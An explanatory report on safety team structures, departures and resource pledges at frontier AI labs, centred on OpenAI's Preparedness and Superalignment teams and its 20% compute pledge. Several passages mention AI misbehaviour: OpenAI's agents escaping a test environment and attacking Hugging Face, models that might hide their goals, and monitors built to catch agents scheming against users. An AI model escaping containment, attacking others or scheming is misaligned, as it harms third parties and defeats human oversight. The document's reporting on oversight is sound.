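A testing team measures dangerous abilities and feeds the results into release decisions. OpenAI's Preparedness team had this job. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI also gave the team safety drills to run and created a Safety Advisory Group, drawn from across the company, to review its findings. The framework covered catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. The Edge Singapore carries a Bloomberg account of how a decision was supposed to work:

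1. The Preparedness team sends a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group.
2. The group analyses the report and sends recommendations to Altman and the board.
3. Altman and his leadership team decide whether to release the system.
4. The board can reverse their decision.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two capability thresholds. OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Test results can therefore trigger a halt, although the testers have no authority to order one.

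This design depends on enough testing time and on which models it covers. Mowshowitz pointed out in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that outsiders will get more out of a model than its testers can demonstrate, so the thresholds need a margin. Short tests reduce that margin. Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days, though an OpenAI spokesperson said this was not a very fair description. The same week, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

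Policy and readiness teams study whether the company, governments and the public are prepared for AGI. They write papers and internal advice but can't block anything. Their influence depends on being able to say unwelcome things, which puts them in conflict with communications staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, described a chilling effect on people trying to publish about AGI risk and said communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. According to Fortune (2024), Altman also rebuked a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI.

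### OpenAI's teams from 2023 to 2026

| Team | Set up | Leaders | End | Where the staff went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | May 2024 | The wider research organisation; several left |
| AGI Readiness | 2024 or earlier | Miles Brundage | October 2024 | Economists to the chief economist, others to various teams |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Joshua Achiam | Early 2026 | Other teams; Achiam became "chief futurist" |
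| Preparedness | October 2023 | Aleksander Mądry, then Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, then a new head from early 2026 | Disputed | Subject leads under the head of safety |

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, Leike in protest. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported Leike's public explanation that safety culture had come second to products. He also complained that his team had struggled to get compute. OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into its general research organisation and presented this as integration. John Schulman, a co-founder like Sutskever, led alignment work until August, when he left for Anthropic.

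OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended when Brundage resigned that October, after more than six years at the company. He gave limits on publishing as one of his reasons, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI. The new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, took over the team's economic research. Brundage did not say where the other team members would go, and at least one of his close colleagues left within weeks, partly because the team no longer existed.

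OpenAI's Mission Alignment team mainly helped explain the company's mission and the effects of AI to employees and the public, according to Data Phoenix. It also checked that internal operations were consistent with the mission. It was closer to a policy team than to a research group, although Gizmodo suggests that it was a successor to Superalignment. The team's name can give that impression, as can OpenAI's description of its concerns, which Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes as keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". When OpenAI disbanded the team, all seven members moved to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI described the change as routine reorganisation. Achiam was to study how the world will change in response to AI, and he resigned about five months later.

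Preparedness has the most complicated history. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry, a professor on leave from MIT, to work on AI reasoning, without announcing it. One former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had for a time been the only person in a safety role with any real power. Candela replaced him and at first shared oversight with Lilian Weng, a safety leader who left that November, according to Tech Digest. In about March 2025 Candela stepped down to become, in his words, "an intern" on a healthcare project, and he later led recruiting. A company spokesperson then said that OpenAI had spread preparedness work over several teams and consolidated its governance under the Safety Advisory Group. In December 2025 the company advertised for a new head of preparedness to deal with harms ranging from cyberattacks to damage to users' mental health, as Fortune (2025) reported.

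In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied it. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), both sides agree that senior staff in different groups now lead the work on each subject, and that the leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. They disagree about whether to call these leads a team. OpenAI had described a similar arrangement in April 2025, so this may be the second time it has dispersed the same work. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Greg Brockman as saying that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model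 development".

Three of the four teams ended or were reorganised when their leader left or moved. This suggests that OpenAI built the teams around particular people, and that a researcher who joined one for its agenda had little assurance that it would continue. Mądry ran Preparedness for about nine months, Candela ran it for about eight, and Schulman led alignment for three, so an experiment that takes a year to plan and run could easily lose two leaders before it finished.

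Preparedness work survived these changes, probably in part because OpenAI had published a framework promising certain tests, which someone had to run no matter who was in charge. Superalignment and AGI Readiness had no comparable list of duties. But a company can rewrite its framework. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the April 2025 version dropped an earlier promise to test models specially trained to perform better in risky fields such as bioengineering.

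### OpenAI's structure at the end of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, merged the safety and research organisations as Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems for about two years, was leaving. Safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title is vice president of research and safety and who reports to Chen. Jain replaced Heidecke, at first as interim head. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

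Chen told Wired that he wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026). In his memo to staff, he also wrote that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever because OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals.

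OpenAI has a separate process for formal decisions, in which the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leaders accept or reject its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. Altman was a member when OpenAI created the committee in May 2024. He was no longer a member by September, when the committee gained the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns, Peters reported for The Verge. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval over company actions, including releases. The committee is the only body with blocking power that does not answer to Altman, but it gets most of its information about a model from the executives who want to release it.

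Soon after the merger, OpenAI used its powers to stop work. Besides restricting Astra, it had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run by 18 August and begun preparing another version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a "safety case", the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that aviation and nuclear companies write. So far these are guidelines that OpenAI expects to revise. If it makes the requirement binding, its safety staff will have a say much earlier, since under the older framework only a Critical finding restricts a model before deployment.

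### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic divides its safety research among several groups. Leike joined in May 2024 to lead alignment work on much the same problems he had studied at OpenAI, such as supervising models more capable than their supervisors. A separate group, the Frontier Red Team, tests models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattack and biology. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 left the final decision on these results to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", so the testers, like OpenAI's Preparedness team, supplied evidence for executives to decide on.

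Anthropic's interpretability team has long been the clearest example of a research group free to pursue a distant goal, a full explanation of how neural networks work. On 3 December 2026 it gave that goal a lower priority. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would concentrate on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but was making good progress in translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main defence. DeepMind's interpretability researchers made a similar change in 2025, giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, a tool they had favoured, after simpler methods proved better at detecting harmful requests.

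Neither team dissolved, and in both cases the researchers gave scientific reasons for the change. An 18-month horizon makes sense for people who expect superintelligence within a few years, but it makes a separate team's work more like an embedded team's and leaves fewer people on the original question.

Google DeepMind combines two of the designs. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan, 2024) describes an organisation, led by Dragan at the time, in which one team works on alignment and interpretability for future systems and also runs tests for dangerous capabilities. Another team, Gemini Safety, handles safety training for current models. Researchers with long-term projects therefore do not have to work on the current product, but they have a manager who is also responsible for it.

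Meta integrated its team early, breaking up Responsible AI in November 2023 and moving most of its members into the group building generative AI products. The team worked more on harms such as bias than on loss of control, so it was not equivalent to Superalignment. Little reliable information exists about safety teams at Meta's newer Superintelligence Labs or at xAI. Both companies have published safety frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, compares these with other companies' frameworks. Readers can't tell from the frameworks how many people carry them out.

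### Headcounts and departures

The most useful headcount for OpenAI is Kokotajlo's estimate, reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and about 16 remained in August 2024. The estimate covers people on any team who were concerned with the long-term risks of very powerful AI, but not the larger number who worked on the safety of existing products. Goldman and other reporters named 13 people who had left by then, including Kokotajlo, so a loss of about 14 is believable. It isn't clear whether Kokotajlo counted new recruits among the 16.

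Shah and his co-authors at DeepMind wrote in August 2024 that their AGI safety and alignment team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, or 90% in total, but they didn't give headcounts. OpenAI lost nearly half of its AGI safety staff during the same months of 2024, so its losses had more to do with OpenAI itself than with a general loss of interest in the subject.

Larger safety headcounts can include people who don't do alignment research. When OpenAI (2025) described its safety organisation in February 2025, it included platform safety teams, which run safeguards by writing usage policies, monitoring how customers use models and acting against misuse. A company that counts these teams can report a large and growing safety staff while its alignment research shrinks.

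It is harder to judge OpenAI's attitude to risk from the resignations. A few days after Superalignment ended, law professor Salib (2024) argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that the departures were alarming. He reasoned that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for a worried researcher, with the strongest models to study and a good position from which to warn others, so such people would leave only if the company had clearly abandoned safety work. He rejected the possibility that their work had become unnecessary, because Sutskever and Leike could have moved to well-paid capabilities research at the same company.

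Salib's answer about obsolete work is more convincing than the rest of his argument. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks and Schulman followed in August, so they gave up less by leaving than Salib supposed. He also concludes that either OpenAI had stopped taking safety seriously or everyone who left was delusional, but people who all take the danger seriously can still disagree about compute, publishing or whether to trust a chief executive. Sutskever had helped remove Altman the previous November and lost the dispute that followed, which was reason enough to leave. Kokotajlo described the exits as uncoordinated, with people "sort of individually giving up". He thought they shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and unready for it, but he could not speak for all of them.

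In 2024, prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought none of this mattered much, because they considered the fear of AI catastrophe overblown and AGI decades away. The incidents of 2026 have weakened that position.

The 2026 departures are more mixed. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke, Achiam, head of ethics Chloé Bakalar and Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group. In the same weeks, OpenAI also lost its revenue chief, a former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy. One of Axios' sources called the changes an overdue clear-out of weak leaders. When commercial executives leave at the same rate, the loss of safety executives is poor evidence that the company has turned against safety in particular. Lists of departed "safety leaders" also combine very different jobs. Gizmodo's includes both Andrea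 Vallone, who worked on how ChatGPT responds to distressed users, and Leike, who studied the control of superintelligence.

Robinson's resignation is more informative because he gave detailed reasons and had seen a dozen launches from the inside. He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. The same month, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over their dealings with an outside evaluator. Whatever the causes, the company also loses knowledge when this many people leave. A former employee told Obsolete that even from inside it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised on safety, whether it had kept those promises, or who was responsible.

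### Separate or integrated

One argument for integration is that a separate safety team can do little by itself. If safety researchers finish their tests after the model is complete, the company has to choose between a late fix and a missed launch. If they work with the people training the model, they can change the data or the rewards while that is still easy. Several AI safety experts told The Information in 2024 that isolating Superalignment might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots usable, is a good precedent for integration. Researchers concerned with long-term alignment, including Leike, developed it, and it spread because product teams wanted it.

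That precedent supports the argument only for safety research that also improves products. Product teams adopted the technique because it made models more useful. They have much less reason to support research on whether a future model might hide its goals, which uses compute but brings no near-term safety benefit and improves no product. Inside a research group, such a project has to compete with the group's own experiments before it reaches the company's quarterly compute review.

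Critics of the July merger worry about who settles disagreements. The newsletter essay *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* argues that the reporting line matters more than the number of departures. For example, a test a week before launch might give an ambiguous result that would take three weeks to follow up properly. If safety and research have separate heads, they argue their cases to the chief executive. If one person runs both, she can settle the matter herself, and people above her may never learn that there was a question. Such questions can also reach senior leaders through the Safety Advisory Group, but only if somebody decides to raise them there.

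Splitting risk assessment by subject creates another gap. Constantin observes that no single team now assesses a model's overall risk. Cybersecurity and AI self-improvement specialists may each judge a model acceptable, although a model that is fairly good at both could be dangerous. Jain is in a position to notice this if she has the time and staff.

OpenAI's record doesn't settle whether safety teams work better when separate or integrated. Superalignment was a separate team with famous leaders and a public promise of compute, yet OpenAI still refused most of its requests for more. The Preparedness team existed, by every account, when the company's agents escaped in July 2026. The merged organisation stopped a major training run a month later, which a sceptic of integration might not have expected. But that followed a public attack on another company, after which almost any structure would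 have led to a pause. A better test would be whether OpenAI delays a launch because of a result that nobody outside the company knows about.

Where safety staff should sit probably depends on their task. Those who fix a model's faults need to work closely with the people who train it, while those who judge whether it is safe enough need a manager who is not responsible for the launch date. Research with no product use needs funding that won't be cut after a bad quarter, which in practice means a separate budget. DeepMind's structure comes fairly close to meeting these needs for research, but not for judging releases, because its testers have the same head as the staff who make the product safe.

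Integrating safety researchers into other teams also makes safety work harder to measure. While Superalignment existed, outsiders could ask how many chips the team had received, and its members knew the answer. Once safety researchers share projects, managers and chips with everyone else, someone has to decide which experiments count as safety research before anyone can calculate their share of compute.

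## OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

A compute commitment is a public promise to give a stated amount or share of compute to a stated purpose. The best-documented example is OpenAI's, made when it set up the Superalignment team in July 2023. People who worked on the team say it received a small fraction of the promised compute. A year after making the promise, OpenAI told US senators that it was keeping it. Both sides may be sincere, because the amount promised varies by a factor of forty depending on how the wording is read.

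### From a prize to a pledge

Altman had earlier talked about endowing a prize, presumably for alignment research. According to the New Yorker passages that Mowshowitz quotes, in several meetings in spring 2023 he seemed to waver, stopped talking about the prize and argued for a team inside OpenAI. Endowing a prize commits the money up front and lets outside researchers compete for it, while an internal team has to keep asking the company's managers for chips.

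OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which contained the pledge, lists Leike and Sutskever as its authors. Their team needed the compute, but other executives controlled most of the supply.

OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways in its announcement. It first said it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later it gave a period and a broader purpose, pledging 20% of the compute "we've secured to date over the next four years" to work on aligning superintelligence. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" on that problem and said it expected many teams to contribute.

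The pledge was so large because the research plan needed a vast amount of compute. The team would build an automated researcher about as good at alignment research as a person, check that it could be trusted, then run it on that compute to work out how to align more capable systems. Two weeks after the announcement, Leike told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that "secured" meant all the compute OpenAI could already use plus everything it had ordered. He said the pledge was much more than a threefold increase on the company's earlier investment in alignment, and that nobody had forced OpenAI to make it.

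One of Wiblin's listeners was already sceptical of the pledge, because OpenAI's compute was growing every year and a fifth of the 2023 total might end up small next to what capabilities research received. Leike replied that the right comparison was with other investments in alignment. He was "pretty confident" that if the team used up its 20% and had a good plan for using more, it would get more.

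### The refusals and the end of the team

The team received far less than the promised 20% in OpenAI's quarterly compute budget, according to Kahn's sources. A team member told TechCrunch, as excerpted by OODA Loop, that leaders often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute, which blocked the team's work. According to the New Yorker, when Leike complained to Murati, the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

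Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. According to some reports, he led the team remotely that winter, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to its work. Leike therefore ran the team without his co-leader for almost six months, more than half of its existence.

Both men left in the same week of May 2024. In posts that Goldman and Kahn quote, Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and that they had finally "reached a breaking point". He wrote that over the previous few months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute, which made the research harder and harder. He also thought the company was "long overdue" in getting serious about the implications of AGI. The posts quoted in Fortune's two reports contain no figure for the team's compute.

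About 25 people remained on the Superalignment team when OpenAI disbanded it. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike publicly, thanking him and describing an approach that put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work to make later, more powerful models safe. The team's purpose had been to prepare for those later models, so OpenAI was changing its research priorities as well as its structure.

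### What 20% could mean

One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. According to the source, it could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year adding up to 20%, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and then most of the compute in the fourth.

Many outsiders thought the pledge was larger than it was, a fifth of all OpenAI's compute however much that grew. In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, wrote in its newsletter that the team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". Wiblin introduced his interview by saying that OpenAI would give the project over 20% of its computational resources. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include chips not yet bought. OpenAI's own sentence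 is easy to misread in the same way, because "over the next four years" comes straight after "secured to date".

The base matters because a lab's compute grows so quickly. If the total grows by a factor *g* each year, a fixed 20% of the July 2023 stock shrinks as a share of the total:

share after *t* years = 0.2 ÷ *g*^*t*

With an assumed *g* of 3, the share falls to 6.7% after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three. The table applies the same growth to all four readings. For simplicity, it assumes the stock stays constant within each year and triples at the end. The last column gives total compute, where 1 means the use of OpenAI's entire July 2023 stock for one year.

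| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 stock every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.8 |
| 5% of the 2023 stock every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| 1–2% of the 2023 stock for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1–2% | 0.3–0.7% | 0.1–0.2% | 0.5–0.6% | 0.2 |
| 20% of all compute as it grows | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 8 |

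Providing a fifth of the growing total would give ten times as much compute as providing a fifth of the 2023 stock every year, and forty times as much as the two smallest readings. Two thirds of that compute would come in the fourth year, when the total is largest. In July 2023, one person could have read the pledge as a fifth of everything and another could have read the same sentence as 5% of a fixed stock, and they would have had no reason to disagree for a year.

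OpenAI's compute stock grew more than threefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that it grew seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, or roughly fourfold a year. A fifth of the stock at the end of 2023 was only 1.2% of the stock at the end of 2025.

The most natural reading of OpenAI's words is probably 20% of the 2023 stock every year. Compute that a company has "secured" is mainly chips or the right to use them, and a company that dedicates chips to a purpose over four years would normally keep them there throughout. The New Yorker's valuation of the pledge, potentially more than a billion dollars, also fits this reading. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. Renting a fifth of them for four years at the long-contract prices of August 2025 would cost between $0.9 billion and $1.2 billion. At the same prices, 5% a year would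 cost less than $300 million. The match is only suggestive, because prices were probably higher in 2023 and the chips that OpenAI had on order that July may have amounted to more or fewer than 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### How much compute the team received

Kahn's sources, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, all said that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Two years later, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told the New Yorker that it actually got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute.

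The 1% to 2% of "the company's compute" might mean a share of the July 2023 stock, but people describing a team's share of its employer's resources more often mean the total at the time. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, it grew about 2.5-fold in the ten months before the team ended, so 1% to 2% of the larger total would equal 2.5% to 5% of the July 2023 stock. The next table shows what part of the promised rate the team was getting in May 2024 under each reading.

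| Reading of the pledge | If 1–2% refers to the July 2023 stock | If 1–2% refers to the May 2024 total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 stock every year | 5–10% of the promise | 12–25% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock every year | 20–40% | 50–100% |
| 1–2% for three years, the rest in the fourth | In line with the promise | More than promised |
| 20% of all compute as it grows | 2–4% | 5–10% |

So the figure that sounds most damning is compatible with OpenAI having been roughly on schedule, if OpenAI always meant the least demanding version of the pledge. On the more natural reading, the team got at most a quarter of the compute it was due.

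The hardware was also poor. A researcher on the team told the New Yorker that most of its compute was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". If the 1% to 2% is a share of chips, the team's share of OpenAI's processing power was lower. For example, 2% of a company's chips, each half as fast as the average, would provide about 1% of its processing power. Older chips also tend to have less memory, which makes experiments slow or impractical on the largest models, the ones the team most needed to study.

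Some of these accounts may come from the same people, since Kahn's six sources, the New Yorker's four and TechCrunch's one were all in or around a team of a few dozen. Most had reason to resent how OpenAI had treated their project. However, Leike complained about compute under his own name, and Kahn's sources took a risk by talking, because OpenAI's exit agreements threatened the equity of departing staff who criticised it. The reports of refused compute requests are stronger evidence than the percentages, because researchers know well how many chips they can use but may know much less about the company's total or how much compute other teams used for alignment.

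Murati's reported remark is more informative than the percentages. If she called the commitment unrealistic, she probably understood it in one of the demanding senses. A promise of 5% of the 2023 stock each year would have been realistic for a company growing this fast, and a promise to deliver most of the compute in 2026 or 2027 could hardly have failed already. However, the remark comes from a single magazine account of a private conversation, and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions in 2024.

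OpenAI did not comment for Kahn's article. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's denial directly follows the statement that researchers believed the company was keeping the better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes that, but it isn't clear whether it also disputes the figure of 1% to 2%. The passage gives no alternative number.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five backed Leike's account and said the problems got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, while one said the team had had them from the start. Both accounts could be true if compute was always short and became shorter, but they suggest different causes. If the shortage began with the crisis, it could have resulted from Sutskever's vote against Altman, and a team with a better-placed leader might have avoided it. A shortage from the first month would mean OpenAI announced the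 pledge without changing its compute budget to match.

It is unclear when the trouble began, partly because the team had existed for only four and a half months before the crisis. Budgets were set quarterly, so executives had perhaps two rounds to start delivering the compute while Sutskever was still there to argue for it. Murati's comment that the commitment had never been realistic supports the source who said the trouble began at once.

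### OpenAI's defence

On 22 July 2024, two months after the team ended, five US senators wrote to Altman with a dozen questions about safety and employment practices. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources" to AI safety research and, if so, what steps it was taking. They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no.

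In a letter to US lawmakers dated 31 July 2024, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was still upholding its commitment. He wrote that OpenAI had promised AI safety "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" over several years, and had always intended this for safety efforts across the company rather than for a specific team (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*, 2024). Altman said much the same the next day in a post that NDTV carries. In his passage on the pledge, Kwon gave no figure for the compute OpenAI had used so far.

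The commitment changed as people restated it:

| Statement | Recipient or purpose | 20% of what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, opening lines (July 2023) | "This effort", mentioned with the new team | Compute secured to date | None given |
| Announcement, later passage | Superintelligence alignment, with many teams contributing | Compute secured to date | Four years |
| Senators' question (July 2024) | Research on AI safety | OpenAI's computing resources | None given |
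| Kwon's reply (July 2024) | AI safety across the company | Resources OpenAI "had secured" | "Multi-year" |
| Altman's post (August 2024) | "Safety efforts across the entire company" | "The computing resources" | None given |

The senators left out that the pledge was for 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by 2023, which made it sound much larger than it was. Kwon restored the date, but so briefly that a reader who didn't know the original wording would probably miss it. Bloomberg's summary of his letter and Altman's post both left it out, so OpenAI got credit for a pledge several times larger than the one it had made.

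Kwon had a better case than his critics allowed about who was meant to receive the compute. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike, the team's leader, said that OpenAI was committing it "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence", broadening the purpose mid-sentence. He was more explicit when Wiblin suggested that the new team might have more compute per person than almost anyone. Leike replied that this was the wrong way to think about it, and that the compute was for solving the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". He said another team that was good at running methods on a large scale might use much of it. Leike had no reason in the summer of 2023 to prepare an excuse for the company, so it is fair to believe that the pledge was never for Superalignment alone.

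Kwon's change of purpose is harder to defend. In 2023 OpenAI promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, and said the new team's work was "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse and disinformation. Leike made the same distinction to Wiblin, saying that fixing jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules) and monitoring for abuse were important but belonged to the ChatGPT product. Under Kwon's wording, all such work could count towards the 20%, even though a company releasing a popular chatbot has to do most of it anyway.

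That makes the 2024 version of the commitment much easier to keep. By the end of 2025, OpenAI could have supplied a fifth of 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 20,000, with a little over 1% of its compute. All its safety work quite likely used more than that. If so, OpenAI was then meeting even the 20%-every-year reading of Kwon's promise, whatever happened to research on superintelligence. When Kwon wrote, the same 20,000 would have been a larger share of OpenAI's compute, about 7% assuming threefold growth. Whether OpenAI was upholding its commitment that July depended on the schedule it had in mind.

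A stronger defence, which OpenAI doesn't seem to have made, is that the research plan called for most of the compute to come late. Leike told Wiblin in 2023 that he didn't think any existing alignment method was ready to run at scale, and that the really large demand for compute would come once the team had an automated researcher to run. A fifth of the 2023 stock, divided among the roughly 25 people left on the team in May 2024, would have been about 800 H100-equivalents each. An executive with customers waiting could reasonably have doubted that they would use the chips well.

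The refusals count against this defence because executives turned down requests for a fraction of the promised amount from researchers with experiments to run and well below 20% of the compute. If OpenAI planned to provide most of the compute in later years, it should also have given the team some assurance of that. Kahn's source said people on the team never learned whether such a plan existed, and OpenAI dissolved the team with more than three of the four years left.

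The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI can technically still keep the back-loaded version of its pledge. To do so, it would need to dedicate compute equal to 14% to 17% of its 2023 stock for one year, which is only about 1% of what it had at the end of 2025. Delivering the compute now would not let the 2023 team run the experiments it had to abandon.

### What the wording left out

OpenAI could have prevented most of this argument with a more exact promise. For example, it could have promised that the Superalignment team, or whichever teams took over its research, could use at least 44 million H100-hours every quarter from October 2023 to September 2027. That is about what 20,000 H100-equivalents provide running continuously. This promise would have specified the recipient and the schedule, and by stating an amount instead of a percentage, it would have avoided the question of what total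 the percentage applied to.

A company may have good reasons to avoid pledging an exact amount. Anyone who knows that 44 million hours is a fifth of OpenAI's compute can work out the total, which rivals would like to know. Research needs also vary, and a team would waste chips in quarters when it isn't ready for a large experiment. OpenAI could have let unused hours carry over to later quarters. To keep its total secret, it could have told its board the amount privately and published only the schedule and the definition of the base for the 20%.

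OpenAI would still have had to say how it measured compute. The team's experience on the oldest cluster shows why a count of chips is a poor measure, and chip-hours can mislead too if other users can interrupt them. The allocation on paper may also differ from what researchers manage to use. A good definition would convert each chip to a common standard and count only time the team could rely on. OpenAI would also have had to define alignment research narrowly enough that product safety work would not count toward the quota.

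OpenAI didn't promise to report on its progress either. In autumn 2023, outsiders had no way to learn that the compute wasn't arriving, and even the team's members couldn't tell whether it was late, because they had never seen a delivery schedule. The public found out only when the team's leaders resigned and their colleagues talked to reporters. If OpenAI had published the share of the pledged compute it had delivered so far each quarter, people would have seen the shortfall or learned that OpenAI was planning for later years.

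Finally, the announcement provided no remedy if OpenAI fell short. It named nobody who could order the chips released and did not require the company to explain why. Leike had to take his complaint to Murati, one of the executives who took part in refusing the requests. A modest remedy would have been to add any shortfall to the next quarter's allocation and report repeated shortfalls to the board, with a written reason from the executive responsible.

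## Pledges of money, outside access and monitoring

Labs also commit resources to safety by paying outside researchers, giving them free use of models, and running systems that monitor what models do. Most of these commitments are tiny compared with a lab's compute budget. Some are easier to check than OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute, because the recipients work outside the lab and can say what they received.

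### Grants to outside researchers

In December 2023, five months after that promise, the Superalignment team and Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, offered $10 million to researchers outside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* describes awards of $100,000 to $2 million for university labs, nonprofits and individuals. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half of it a stipend and half for compute and other research costs. At the long-contract prices of August 2025, $75,000 would rent about six H100s for a year, which is enough for a student to study small, freely downloadable models but not to train anything near the frontier.

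OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a list of recipients, the total it paid, or the split between its own money and Schmidt's. The team that ran the programme was gone by the following May. Outsiders can't easily add up the grants, though OpenAI may well have paid every dollar.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropists in October 2023. The fund has a little over $10 million and is now run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that the same four companies founded. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 organisations that had received more than $5 million between them. More than half of their projects concern biology or cybersecurity. Apollo Research's project is closer to alignment, because it aims to build monitors that catch AI agents scheming against their users.

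The fund asked for these proposals in late 2024 and took a year to announce the winners. In between, the independent institute that managed the fund closed and the Frontier Model Forum took over, so the labs' own association now manages grants for independent research on the labs' models. The Forum's overview, *AI Safety Fund*, reports two completed rounds and some money left, but not how much each company contributed.

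The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute created in 2025, is the largest of the shared funds. It began with £15 million, according to the UK government's grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, and Anthropic was among the first backers. OpenAI added $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) in early 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* puts the first round at more than £27 million for over 60 projects, so OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the money. Google, which owns DeepMind, is not listed as a backer.

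More than 800 teams applied to the UK AI Security Institute for funding. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60 in its first announcement. It published the names of those 60, so anyone can check the awards one by one, but it has not published how much each backer has paid in or how much each project has received so far.

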